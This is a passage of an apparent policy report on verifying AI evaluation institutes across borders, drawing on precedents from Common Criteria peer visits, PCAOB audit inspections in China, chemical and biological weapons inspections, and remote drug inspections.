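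Accreditation may provide some of the assurance that peer visits would, since an accreditation body also examines competence and independence. But accreditors in different countries don't yet apply the EU's requirements in the same way. European Accreditation's *Workshop on Regulation (EU) 2024/482*, an announcement for an April 2026 meeting, mentions several unresolved issues, especially with laboratories. Corporate ties also raise a question of independence. atsec, a private certifier authorised at the high level, has approved two laboratories in its own corporate group. This doesn't mean that its certificates are wrong, but foreign governments might reasonably want to see how it keeps certification separate from testing.

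Neither side has published a comparison of how often private and government certifiers miss serious flaws. Without one, the CCRA's members are defending a principle about who should vouch for whom, and it is unclear whether the disputed certificates are worse, or by how much.

### How much security agencies have conceded

The CCRA is good evidence that an agency with secrets can let foreign officials read its evaluation files and question its staff. The visits follow a written procedure. The members include India, Pakistan, Israel, Turkey, Malaysia, Qatar and most of NATO's larger members, and they are not all close allies. So an AI institute's connection to a security agency is not enough reason to rule out a visit.

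China and Russia are not members of the CCRA, so it offers no evidence about visits between strategic rivals. Its members also chose an easy subject, since the products are commercial and developers apply for certificates to help sell them. Visitors under an EAL2 ceiling will seldom need to see source code or the most advanced attack methods. Only the smaller European group regularly shared such knowledge, and all of its members belonged to the EU or were close partners.

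Peer visits also do not address one conflict of interest. An intelligence agency may want to exploit flaws in products that its certifier examines. If the agency learned of a flaw and kept it out of the certification file, visitors who read the file could not tell. A government that wanted to use a model's cyber abilities could have a similar reason to leave them out of the report its partners see.

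## American inspection of audit firms in China

Since 2022, American inspectors have been able to examine Chinese accounting firms, even though China and the United States are strategic rivals. The inspectors work for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of companies whose shares trade in the United States. The PCAOB inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, but China refused it full access for over a decade.

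An accounting firm examines a company's accounts and reports whether investors can rely on them. An AI evaluator plays roughly the same role for governments. The accounting firm's working papers record what the auditors checked, whom they asked and how they reached their opinion. PCAOB inspectors read these papers and question the auditors, much as inspectors in a study audit compare a report with the laboratory's records.

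### Years of refusal

China objected to American inspections on grounds of secrecy and sovereignty. Lee (2022), in *Updates on Audit Oversight Cooperation Between U.S. PCAOB and Chinese Authorities*, traces the dispute to rules issued in 2009 by the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), which regulates the country's stock markets. The rules required foreign regulators to get Chinese approval for any on-site inspection, and either to let Chinese officials lead it or to rely on the results of a Chinese inspection. Auditors in China also said that handing over their papers would break Chinese law and might disclose state secrets, according to Conventus Law's *Agreement could resolve conflict over PCAOB inspection of auditors*.

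The host country's authority normally leads inspections in the OECD's system too, but foreign experts evaluate that authority. The PCAOB had no similar basis for trusting Chinese inspections.

The two sides tried twice to compromise. In 2013 they signed a memorandum on exchanging information for enforcement cases, but it left inspections unresolved. In 2016 they agreed on a pilot inspection of one mainland firm. The PCAOB couldn't finish it because Chinese authorities withheld some working papers and redacted others, citing sensitive information or state secrets. In December 2021 the PCAOB complained that Chinese authorities would allow access only under a cooperative agreement, but kept taking positions that prevented the two sides from completing or implementing one.

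### The threat to bar Chinese companies

In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which requires the PCAOB to determine each year whether a foreign government's position prevents it from inspecting or investigating audit firms "completely". If so, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, identifies the companies that use those firms. If a company is identified three years in a row, its shares can no longer trade on American exchanges or over the counter.

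As a milder penalty in the meantime, companies on the list must name any Chinese Communist Party officials on their boards and disclose how much of their stock foreign government bodies own.

The PCAOB made its first finding against mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021, so trading bans could have begun in 2024. Congress had been considering bills to cut this three-year period to two years. It later shortened the period, a change the PCAOB's chair welcomed in December 2022, according to the PCAOB's *All International Updates*.

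The 2021 finding named 35 audit firms in mainland China and 28 in Hong Kong. Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* (2022) reports that 15 firms had affected clients. Those clients were more than 160 public companies with a combined market value of about $1.5 trillion. By November 2022 the SEC had conclusively identified 165 companies, and its chair, Gary Gensler, said roughly 200 could lose their American listings.

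The finding applies to a whole jurisdiction. The PCAOB has to be able to choose any registered firm and any audit, so if China refused access to the audit papers of one state-owned oil company, private companies with nothing to hide could lose their listings too. Those companies therefore had a strong reason to want a settlement. The penalty was also hard to use for a minor obstruction, since the PCAOB could not bar only the company whose papers were missing.

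### The three tests in the 2022 protocol

China began to give way in the spring of 2022. In April the CSRC proposed deleting the rule that Chinese officials must lead inspections. That month it also started helping with documents for three investigations that the PCAOB had opened in March. On 26 August the PCAOB, the CSRC and China's finance ministry signed a Statement of Protocol. PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022), issued the same day, sets out three tests of complete access:

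1. The PCAOB alone chooses the firms, the audits and the potential violations it examines, without consulting Chinese authorities.
2. Its staff can see complete working papers and keep the information they need.
3. They can interview, and take testimony from, everyone associated with those audits.

The governments did not publish the protocol. They published their own summaries, which differ on several points:

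| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Inspectors see everything, with nothing withheld or redacted | Chinese authorities obtain the papers and transfer them |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff directly | Chinese officials take part and assist |
| Use of the information | The PCAOB can pass it to the SEC for any SEC purpose, including enforcement | Oversight applies to audit firms, not to the companies they audit |

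Both accounts of the interviews could be accurate, because an American could ask the questions while a Chinese official sat in the room. The third test provides for direct interviews but does not mention private ones. JD Supra's *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection* adds that the PCAOB could use its own stenographers to make official English transcripts. The transcripts protect the record, but an employee might still hesitate to volunteer doubts in front of an official from their own government.

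American officials were cautious about the agreement. WilmerHale's *Three Reasons the PCAOB's Agreement With China May Not Have Changed* (2022) noted that both the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, and Gensler said the agreement still had to be shown to work in practice. The PCAOB had until the end of the year to decide whether China was still obstructing it.

### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

The PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong from September to November 2022. According to a statement by Williams in PCAOB (2022), they stayed for nine weeks, about three weeks longer than usual, and the team was more than double the normal size. They inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen from mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong, and reviewed eight engagements (pieces of audit work for particular clients).

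PCAOB staff chose the eight engagements to test China's promises. According to the PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (December 2022), staff listed the types of audit that China had previously refused to open, then selected from that group, including audits of large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries. They started with three clients at one firm and two at the other. They then added one engagement at each firm where the firm had done part of the work for another auditor, and an eighth after a firm disclosed new information on the first day.

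The firms and the Chinese authorities learned of the selections only after the protocol was signed. The inspection reportedly began on 19 September, more than three weeks after the signing, so they still had some warning. Notice matters less here than in a drug factory inspection, because the auditors had already finished the work under review. They could prepare their answers, but they could change the evidence only by altering old files.

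The PCAOB also set deadlines for two batches of documents, one halfway through the inspection and one at the end, and received both on time. On 22 August, before the signing, its investigators had given the CSRC a list of witnesses for their separate investigations. The CSRC arranged for the witnesses to appear, and the investigators finished taking the scheduled testimony on 11 November.

On 15 December the PCAOB concluded that its access had been complete and withdrew its 2021 finding, resetting the countdown to delisting. Williams said the decision meant only that the PCAOB could inspect the firms completely, and warned against reading it as "a clean bill of health".

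The PCAOB published the inspection reports in May 2023. It had found deficiencies in all four engagements it reviewed at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. In these seven cases the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions, but the clients' accounts were not necessarily false. The PCAOB reviewed only eight engagements and had looked for risky and sensitive ones, so the rates can't be applied to Chinese audits in general. Williams had said the previous December that the preliminary findings resembled those from first inspections in other countries.

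The reports show that access led to substantive inspections. In November 2023 the PCAOB imposed $7.9 million in fines in settlements with three China-based firms and four individuals.

### How the inspectors handled sensitive papers

The protocol allowed "view only" treatment for a limited set of restricted data, such as information that identifies individuals. Inspectors could read this material under supervision but would not automatically receive a copy. This is a form of managed access, with the important difference that inspectors could keep material they needed to support a finding.

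The two governments described the result differently. The PCAOB reported that it saw complete papers with no redactions. According to Orrick (2022), however, the CSRC said that China had processed some personal information in the documents to meet its security requirements. It isn't clear what the processing involved. The PCAOB may have regarded it as part of the agreed treatment of restricted data, or the CSRC may have written its statement partly to reassure people in China that the government had protected them.

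A more important safeguard applied before the auditor received any information. Davis Polk pointed out that the proposed Chinese rules made companies primarily responsible for protecting state secrets, so a company would have to consider what was secret before giving it to its auditor. The CSRC also argued that working papers generally contain no state secrets, because they record how the auditor checked the accounts. China could therefore let the Americans see complete files while companies kept the most sensitive facts out of them. This doesn't necessarily weaken the inspection. If an auditor lacked evidence for an important figure, the working papers should have a gap, and an inspector could ask about it.

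Hong Kong was a useful compromise on location. Chinese securities law prohibits foreign regulators from directly investigating or collecting evidence in the country without Chinese involvement. Hong Kong is part of China but has its own legal system and rules for visitors, and in autumn 2022 the mainland still required travellers to quarantine. The American inspectors could work there on Chinese territory without setting up in a mainland office. The audit records had to leave the mainland, and South China Morning Post's *US regulators complete inspection* reported that China had never before allowed this for an inspection.

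### Companies that moved out of reach

In August 2022, two weeks before the protocol, five of China's largest state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange: PetroChina, Sinopec, a Sinopec subsidiary in Shanghai, China Life Insurance and the aluminium producer Chalco. Lee thought this probably signalled that the government put security above the benefits of an American listing. Once a company has left, the PCAOB has no reason to inspect its future audits. China may have found it easier to promise complete access because some of its most sensitive companies were leaving.

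Changing auditors is another possible way to limit inspections. Bloomberg reported in February 2023 that Chinese authorities had urged state-owned companies to stop using the Big Four international accounting networks over data security concerns. If a company remains listed in the United States, switching alone would do little to limit inspections, because the PCAOB can inspect any registered Chinese firm that signs its audit. Switching matters more if the company has left the American market, or if it is a subsidiary or partner of a listed group and a local firm does only part of the group's audit.

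Just after the protocol, CLS Blue Sky Blog reported that the SEC's accounting chief had warned Chinese companies about the risks of changing auditors (*SEC Accounting Chief Warns Chinese Companies About Risks of Changing Auditors*, 2022). In December 2025, the PCAOB sanctioned an American audit firm for violations that included failing to supervise an unregistered accounting firm in China, according to the PCAOB's *All Auditor Updates*.

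An AI institute could reduce a foreign auditor's access in the same way, by giving its most sensitive tests to a contractor or military laboratory that the agreement did not cover. To prevent this, the agreement would have to cover the finding itself and everyone who contributed to it.

### Access in 2025 and 2026

The arrangement is still in place, but the American government trusts it less than the PCAOB's 2022 announcement might suggest. The PCAOB does not appear to have made a new finding of obstruction against China. In July 2025, on Williams's last day as chair, the PCAOB permanently barred a Hong Kong firm, Centurion ZD, and its only partner over audits of the coffee chain Luckin and two other companies. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025) quoted Williams citing the case as an example of what access to Chinese auditors made possible.

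The SEC's present chair, Paul Atkins, has been more sceptical. In February 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that the PCAOB's new members would examine whether there was "robust access by competent auditors operating by our rules". Roland (2026), in *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, described this as a response to suspicions that China was gaming the agreement. Such suspicions are hard to confirm from outside, because the protocol is secret and an inspector may not know what is missing from a file.

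In October 2026 the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, the first visit to the mainland by a PCAOB chair, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). He watched PCAOB staff inspect audit firms in Shanghai, then met the CSRC's chairman and a vice-minister of finance in Beijing. Caixin reported that the American side said it was not lowering its standards and that continued full access was essential. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) described the trip as part of an effort to sustain the 2022 agreement. The Shanghai inspections show at least that the inspectors no longer have to do all their work in Hong Kong.

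American policy could weaken China's reason to co-operate with inspections. In July 2026 two members of Congress asked the SEC to restrict access to capital markets for companies that the Defense Department lists as linked to the Chinese military, as Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar* (2026) reported. The department had added 65 entities to the list in June. If the SEC excluded companies on military grounds even when their auditors allowed inspections, China would have less to lose by blocking access to audit files again.

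### Whether the arrangement could work for AI tests

The Chinese case is the best evidence so far that a rival will accept intrusive inspections if it wants something badly enough. The 2013 memorandum and the 2016 pilot relied on goodwill, and neither produced complete access. China signed the protocol twenty months after Congress passed the 2020 law. Williams credited the law with making access possible. The timing supports that view, though Williams also had reason to credit the law because the inspectors needed Congress's continued backing.

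For AI, the three tests would be a good starting point. B's auditors could choose any of the weapons-risk tests A had run, read the complete logs and interview the people who did the work. Like the PCAOB, they could also check whether A's promises were real by first asking for the kind of file A had previously refused to share. Private interviews would be a sensible addition.

Secrecy would be much harder to manage in inspections of AI evaluators than in financial audits. A company can often keep state secrets out of its audit papers because an auditor mainly needs evidence about money. In a test of biological weapons risk, the evidence is itself sensitive, so A could not remove the sensitive material without leaving B's auditors unable to judge the test. Leaving it in might give a rival useful information about weapons or about what A's specialists knew.

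Two episodes from 2026 suggest where Chinese co-operation may stop. In November, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *FDA Blocked from Inspecting Clinical Trial Site at a Chinese Military Hospital* (2026) reported that American inspectors were refused an inspection at a military site, in a field where they regularly work in China. Razdan's *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (2026) describes how Chinese technology companies declined in July to meet advisers to the US Congress who were on a fact-finding trip. The companies didn't lose access to any market by declining, so the episode shows little about how they would respond to real pressure, but it does suggest that they wouldn't volunteer for an inspection.

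Like the FDA, the PCAOB inspected companies, not the host country's regulator. The published summaries of the protocol do not indicate that the CSRC, the closest counterpart to a national AI institute, had to give the Americans access to its own files.

There is no obvious way to reproduce the penalty in AI testing. The United States controlled access to a stock market that Chinese companies valued, and the 2020 law set the time limit, the body that would decide and the consequence. A country could likewise stop accepting an institute's findings after two years without access, but the institute has no sales to lose. The country could instead threaten to withhold something that developers in the institute's country need, such as advanced chips, but a disagreement about test logs would then become part of a much larger trade dispute. The disagreement would also be more likely to spoil any co-operation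 on AI that the two governments had begun.

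## Foreign inspectors at chemical and biological sites

Chinese companies could keep state secrets out of the files that American inspectors read because the inspectors were checking audits, but weapons inspectors visit sites where the work itself may be secret. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons and lets the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspect sites in its member states. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectors and no agreed way to check compliance.

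### Routine and challenge inspections

Members of the chemical treaty declare certain sites to the OPCW, which sends its own staff to inspect them. According to NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, the managers of a chemical plant have up to three hours to brief the inspectors on the site, its main activities, its safety rules and any restrictions on access. The inspectors can then enter the site, ask questions and examine records, within the limits of their mandate and any agreement already negotiated for that plant.

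Routine inspections can't find a weapons plant that a government never declared, so the treaty also provides for challenge inspections. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any facility, declared or not, in another member state that it suspects of breaking the treaty.

The treaty's rules, which appear in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, set a deadline for most steps:

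1. The requesting state identifies the site, the rule it thinks the other state has broken, and the information behind its suspicion.
2. The OPCW tells the host which site it will inspect at least 12 hours before the team reaches the country. The team includes no nationals of either state, but the requesting state names an observer.
3. The host may propose a different perimeter, as long as it encloses the whole area requested. It must bring the team to the perimeter within 36 hours of its arrival in the country. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours later, the host's perimeter stands.
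4. In the meantime, the inspectors watch the exits, check departing vehicles, and take air, soil and wipe samples along the perimeter.
5. The host must let them inside within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

Including the 12 hours' notice, a host that uses every deadline has five days before inspectors enter a building. It could remove papers in that time, but would find it harder to dismantle a production line or clean up every trace of a chemical. An AI evaluator's evidence consists mostly of files, so five days would be far more useful to an evaluator with something to hide than to a chemical plant. The inspectors also may not search people or private cars leaving the site. This matters little when they are looking for a tonne of nerve agent, but at an AI evaluator's site it would let someone carry out a hard drive in a pocket.

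No state has requested a challenge inspection. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, considered a possible request after the April 2018 attack on Douma, which killed about 43 people, and called it "uncharted territory". States may be reluctant partly because the rules require them to make a formal accusation and disclose the information behind it, which may come from spies. If the inspectors then find nothing, the requesting state has exposed its sources and strengthened the state it accused.

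### Managed access in the chemical treaty

British officials developed managed access while governments were still negotiating the treaty. They held practice challenge inspections at their own military sites, including a nuclear weapons store and a signals establishment, to see whether a host could show that it was complying without revealing unrelated secrets.

Under the treaty, the host and the inspectors negotiate how far the team may go in each part of the site. The host may:

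- remove sensitive papers from offices;
- cover equipment, stores and displays with shrouds;
- log off computers and turn off instruments that display data;
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the treaty's lists, or the substances those chemicals break down into;
- let inspectors choose only a certain number or percentage of buildings or rooms to enter;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

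If the host withholds full access, it must make "every reasonable effort" to address the inspectors' concern in another way. It might lift part of a shroud, for example, or let them look into a room from the doorway. It must not use national security to hide a breach of the treaty.

Limits on sample analysis protect company secrets well. A sample from a reactor could reveal a manufacturer's ingredients, but with an instrument that reports only listed chemicals, inspectors would learn whether the sample contained sarin and nothing about the product. However, they would also miss a new poison that isn't on the lists.

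Random selection leaves some doubt, and how much depends on how many rooms the inspectors may enter. Suppose a building has 60 rooms, three of them contain evidence of a violation, and the inspectors may choose 12. The chance that they miss all three is (48 × 47 × 46)/(60 × 59 × 58), or about 51%. If they may choose 30, it falls to about 12%. If only one room contains evidence, they will miss it 80% of the time with 12 choices and half the time with 30. A government might not risk cheating at those odds. But finding nothing in 12 rooms would be weak evidence of innocence for the state that asked for the inspection.

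### American limits on inspections

The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but its 1998 law implementing the treaty limits inspections in two ways. The President may refuse a request to inspect any American facility if the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States" (official text, GovInfo). No one may send a sample collected in an inspection to a laboratory outside the country (*22 USC 6724*, OpenJurist).

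The President's power to refuse an inspection and the rule on samples both restrict inspectors more than managed access does. Under managed access, the treaty lets a host protect secrets during an inspection, but the host must still give access and provide an alternative answer wherever it withholds something. The President can refuse the whole inspection without providing any alternative. The sample rule requires any laboratory analysis to take place in the United States, so no foreign laboratory could check a result that another government disputed.

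According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), the provisions were meant to protect national security and companies' confidential information. Supporters of the treaty objected that blocking a challenge inspection would violate one of the treaty's basic premises, and that the treaty would become less effective if other countries copied the American terms. They had hoped to change the provisions before the bill became law, but Congress put the bill, unamended, into a large spending act.

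No state has requested a challenge inspection, so no President has had to decide whether to block one. The power to block one may still discourage requests. If an AI agreement had the same clause, the US government could probably use it to keep foreign auditors out of CAISI.

### Reciprocal visits to biological sites

The most ambitious attempt to inspect biological sites by agreement began after Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet research director, defected to Britain in late 1989 and described a secret biological weapons programme. He had worked for Biopreparat, which the Soviet Union set up in 1973 as a civilian cover for weapons research. Under pressure from Britain and the United States, President Mikhail Gorbachev invited their experts to visit Biopreparat's institutes.

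*The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) gives the fullest account. David Kelly, a British microbiologist, was the only person to take part in every visit, so the account is first-hand but comes from one side.

| Date | Sites | What the visitors found |
|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | Four Biopreparat institutes | Explosive test chambers, and research on plague and smallpox that officials could not properly explain |
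| December 1991 | Three American government sites and a vaccine contractor | Derelict remains of the weapons programme that the United States ended in 1969, and working test grids |
| October 1993 and January 1994 | Four Russian sites, one for the second time | Large-scale production in hardened buildings and space for weapons-filling lines |
| February 1994 | Two Pfizer sites and an American government animal disease laboratory | At one Pfizer site, remains of an anthrax plant from the 1940s |
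| March 1994 | Evans Medical, a British company | No prohibited work |

The first visits went badly. Long negotiations among the three governments over the number of sites, the duration of each visit and the conditions of access gave the Soviet side time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, officials closed the plague laboratories and some test chambers, claiming quarantine rules required it. At another institute, technical staff admitted working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's own former institute, the hosts said a contained milling machine was for grinding salt.

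The three governments signed the Trilateral Agreement in September 1992 to formalize the visits. Russia agreed to accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time, provided that commercial secrets were protected. Visitors were supposed to give 24 hours' notice, though travel often made the notice period longer. The governments left visits to military sites for further negotiation.

Even at civilian sites, the parties disagreed over what counted as one site. The agreement allowed the visitors four sites in each round, and some Russian sites shared their grounds with other organisations the visitors also suspected. Russia defined each site by legal ownership and offered access to the neighbouring buildings only if the visitors gave up another site on their list.

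Russia chose company sites for some of its return visits. Pfizer worried so much about its commercial secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it would admit the Russians. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to harm the company's business, but they alarmed the American drug industry for years afterwards. Evans Medical had an easier time. The Russians suspected it of making anthrax, but it had packaged anthrax vaccine that another agency made for British troops. Government advisers helped the company prepare, and it gave the visitors the access they asked for and showed that it had not broken the treaty.

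According to parliamentary records, a British minister still refused to name any of the sites in 1999, citing commercial confidentiality. Kelly published the names three years later.

### Why the visits ended

The process broke down over military sites, which the Americans and British wanted to visit because they believed that Biopreparat was only a peripheral part of the weapons programme. In 1994 the three sides discussed "Rules of the Road" for such visits. These limited each visit to two days, defined sites narrowly and required the parties to agree on the objectives beforehand. Russia also gave a presentation on its past weapons work, but the other two governments found it inadequate, and their teams never entered a Russian military biological site.

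Kelly and David Franz, one of the American participants, drew different lessons from this. Kelly thought that reciprocity had weakened the inquiry by letting Russia make counter-accusations and shift attention to Western laboratories, and that tougher negotiation might have prevented it. But reciprocity also kept the process going, and probably helped Russian officials persuade the directors of secret laboratories to open them. Franz, in an interview published by the Virtual Biosecurity Center (2011), recalled bargaining in Moscow over how many laboratories each side could visit and what the hosts could cover up. Franz thought that the Americans had tried too hard to force a confession, and that both sides should have sent more scientists and treated the matter as a shared problem.

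Political interest faded as other business with Russia took priority. The Russian foreign minister sent the last letter in April 1996, and the American government didn't answer it.

The visits confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the sites and supported the conclusion that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty after 1975, although the visitors found no conclusive proof of weapons production. Without defectors, they might not have known which explanations to doubt. A second defector, who had taken part in the early visits on the Soviet side, later confirmed that the hosts had deceived the visitors. Kelly concluded that managed access had failed because it requires a high level of co-operation, and that a host who abuses it can create new suspicions.

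### The inspection protocol of 2001

From 1995 to 2001, members of the BWC negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it in July 2001. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau write in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* that other governments knew the United States was critical of the draft, but few expected it to reject the negotiations as well.

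The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the protocol would not improve their ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The first objection arises because much biological equipment has both peaceful and military uses. A fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, so inspectors who saw one would still have to judge what the owner intended. Another American official, John Bolton, argued in January 2002 that flawed agreements would increase the danger of biological warfare because they did not confront the real problem. The second objection came partly from industry, and Kelly thought the drug companies' reaction to the 1994 visits contributed to the rejection.

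*Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) follows the negotiations in Geneva and gives the supporters' view that the United States was accusing other countries of breaking the treaty but wanted to discard the only proposed means of investigating such accusations. Rissanen argued that a verification system would leave "less room for loose accusations" and give governments a legitimate way to act against proven violators. The European Union continued to call for a legally binding agreement. Britain called the failure a disappointment, but its April 2002 proposals no longer asked for the protocol.

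The United States proposed instead that states clear up suspicions by mutual consent and that an international team could investigate unusual disease outbreaks. The host would keep control of the area under investigation, and the team would have no right to enter suspected facilities. Rissanen thought this inadequate. In December 2001, less than two hours before a conference of BWC members was due to end, the American delegation proposed permanently disbanding the negotiating group. The conference adjourned for almost a year without a final declaration.

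The Russian visits give both sides some support. They showed that experts can learn a great deal from a site even when its managers lie to them, but those experts had defectors' information to guide them, which the protocol could not guarantee. Kelly favoured better inspection procedures but doubted that any existing procedure could determine whether Russia had permanently given up biological weapons. The American case was weaker on what should replace the protocol, because an investigation that needs the suspected state's consent and can't enter its laboratories would have found even less.

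### Voluntary visits to biodefence laboratories

After nearly a decade of deadlock, France proposed in 2011 that BWC members review one another's work voluntarily. Espona (2024), in *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives*, describes the six peer reviews held between 2013 and 2022. France, Germany, Morocco, Georgia and Kyrgyzstan hosted one each, and Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg hosted one jointly. Most reviews concentrated on laws and safety rules, while two examined whether a particular laboratory complied with the treaty.

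Germany opened its military microbiology institute in Munich to foreign visitors in August 2016. The institute develops tests and treatments for diseases such as anthrax and plague, so it has to keep microbes that a weapons programme could use. Germany invited every BWC member, received more applications than it could accept, and chose 20 government representatives, balanced by region. They came from countries including Algeria, Indonesia, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany also invited an academic observer, Filippa Lentzos of King's College London.

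*Increasing transparency in biodefence* (Lentzos, 2016) describes the visit. The visitors first heard briefings on German law and the institute's research. Twelve of them then toured about 60 rooms in two groups, and two later put on protective suits and entered the high-containment laboratory while the others watched through a window. The institute told them it held more than 400 strains of anthrax bacteria. The visitors could read documents up to the lowest level of classification and glance at laboratory notebooks, but not copy them. Their hosts took any photographs and kept them. The institute had covered the nameplates on doors and removed names from uniforms.

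The visitors could not enter a few rooms because workers were removing asbestos from the building, and other rooms were locked until an escort found the key. The visitors also asked for a safety incident report but didn't receive it. They assumed this was an oversight or that there had been too little time, and did not press for it, though a real inspector should have.

The visitors spent an hour discussing their findings without the hosts. One pointed out that the types of microbe in the collection could be misused. Others replied that they had seen no sign of a weapon or a means of delivering one. The visitors concluded in their report that the institute's work was consistent with peaceful purposes, but the person leading the discussion refused to use the words "full compliance" because the visitors had not seen everything. The German foreign ministry had said at the start that such visits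 were no substitute for verification and not necessarily a clear sign of compliance.

Germany had modelled the rules on chemical weapons inspections, so the visitors could conduct formal interviews, ask for photographs and check the building's coordinates. They used none of these powers, because they felt them out of place on a friendly visit. Lentzos concluded that future visits should focus more on talking with staff about their procedures, since it is hard to judge the purpose of biological research from the equipment alone. Auditors who came to an AI institute as guests might likewise feel too polite to ask for a missing file.

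Georgia held its review in November 2018 because Russia had publicly accused a public health laboratory in the capital, Tbilisi, of working on weapons. Georgia chose 19 experts from 17 countries through an open call, and four of them entered the high-containment laboratory. The experts reported that they had seen nothing inconsistent with peaceful purposes. No Russian took part, so the visit could reassure other governments but was unlikely to settle the dispute with Russia.

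Some BWC members are sceptical of these reviews because the host decides who visits, what they examine and what they may see. Espona adds that the reviews follow no common format, which makes them hard to compare, and that nobody knows how long their effects last. Some participants in the French review said they would have preferred a formal verification system.

### What the hosts protected

Hosts had three main kinds of secret to protect. The first was military weakness, since a complete list of the diseases an army can detect would also reveal the ones it can't. The second was companies' manufacturing processes. The third was laboratories' hazardous knowledge, such as how to grow or spread a microbe, which inspectors might take home.

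| Protection | Could inspectors still answer their question? |
|---|---|
| Covering unrelated equipment | Yes, if the host showed in another way that it was irrelevant |
| Reporting only listed chemicals | Yes for those chemicals, no for new ones |
| Letting inspectors choose a sample of rooms | Partly, depending on the size of the sample |
| Allowing documents to be read but not copied | Yes for a short record, but less so for long ones that need analysis |
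| Hiding the names of staff | Usually, unless the question concerned a person's qualifications or independence |
| Closing rooms for unexplained safety reasons | No |
| Excluding neighbouring buildings by ownership | No |

The useful protections withheld information that the inspectors did not need. Evans Medical could protect its processes because the Russians wanted to know only whether it was making anthrax. The hosts at Obolensk closed the rooms that the visitors had come to see and offered nothing in their place. The same measure can therefore be reasonable at one site and obstructive at another. Quarantine is a good reason to keep an unvaccinated visitor out of a plague laboratory, but the host can still show the room through a window, as Germany did.

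Hazardous know-how is hardest to protect when states are asked about it directly. Kelly recommended that states describe their past weapons programmes to one another in confidence, so that they could give technical details without publishing them. This reduces the danger only if the states trust one another with the information.

### The biological treaty in 2026

BWC members are again discussing verification, in a working group that began after their 2022 conference. Compliance and verification is one of its seven subjects. Dando and Whitby (2025) thought the treaty was unlikely to be strengthened rapidly, but argued that an effective system would eventually need declarations, visits and inspections like those of the chemical treaty.

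The group held its second-to-last session in August 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported that delegations had made progress on a body to review new science but disagreed strongly about controls on transferring biological materials and technology. They had five negotiating days left to finish recommendations for a conference in 2027. When the group met again in Geneva in December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted that the treaty still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Even if the group agrees on recommendations, members would have to negotiate the terms of any inspections, including the protections for military and commercial secrets that divided them in 2001.

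## Remote and document-only inspection of medicines since 2020

The Covid-19 pandemic forced drug regulators to find out how much they could check without travelling. From 2020 they reviewed factories' records remotely, and toured production lines and questioned staff by video. A government that couldn't get its inspectors into a foreign AI institute would have to rely on similar methods.

### The methods and their names

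In August 2020 the International Coalition of Medicines Regulatory Authorities (ICMRA) set up a working group to compare experience. According to MHRA's *Global reflections on international inspection transformation* (2021), a post by the group's chair at the British medicines regulator, its members included the FDA, EMA, the World Health Organization and the regulators of Japan, Brazil, Singapore and Saudi Arabia. Their review, ICMRA's *Reflections on the regulatory experience of remote approaches to GCP and GMP* (2021), covers drug factories and clinical trials. It describes four methods:

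- document review, in which the company sends files or puts them on a shared platform;
- live video tours, in which an employee carries a camera around the site while the inspector gives directions;
- access to data, either through a read-only login or by watching an employee's shared screen;
- interviews with staff by video.

Regulators accepted pre-recorded tours only in exceptional cases, since a company could easily film around a problem. Some companies were nervous about giving inspectors a login and offered to have an employee operate the system instead. ICMRA's members could accept this if it did not harm the inspection, but found that it took longer. Using an employee also lets the company see exactly what the inspector is looking for. Some clinical trial databases weren't available remotely because they also held other companies' confidential data.

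A few regulators also bought the software that drug companies use to analyse chemical samples, so they could examine the data in their own offices. Others asked government officials based near a factory to walk through it with a camera while the inspectors directed them from abroad. These walk-throughs required the company's agreement, and legal or safety concerns prevented some authorities from using them.

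Regulators disagreed on what to call this work, using "remote inspection", "distant assessment" and "remote evaluation". ICMRA gives two reasons for avoiding the word "inspection": the remote methods are more limited, and in some countries different laws govern inspections and remote evaluations. Where the laws differ, an inspector's power to demand records, copy them or penalise obstruction may not extend to a video call, so regulators had to consider whether they would have equivalent powers. The FDA uses the term "remote regulatory assessment", in guidance it first drafted in July 2022.

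### What the 2021 review found

Remote methods worked best when the evidence was already electronic. Inspectors could examine a clinical trial's databases remotely, and they generally saw the same documents as they would have on site. Sites with extensive paper records were much harder to inspect this way.

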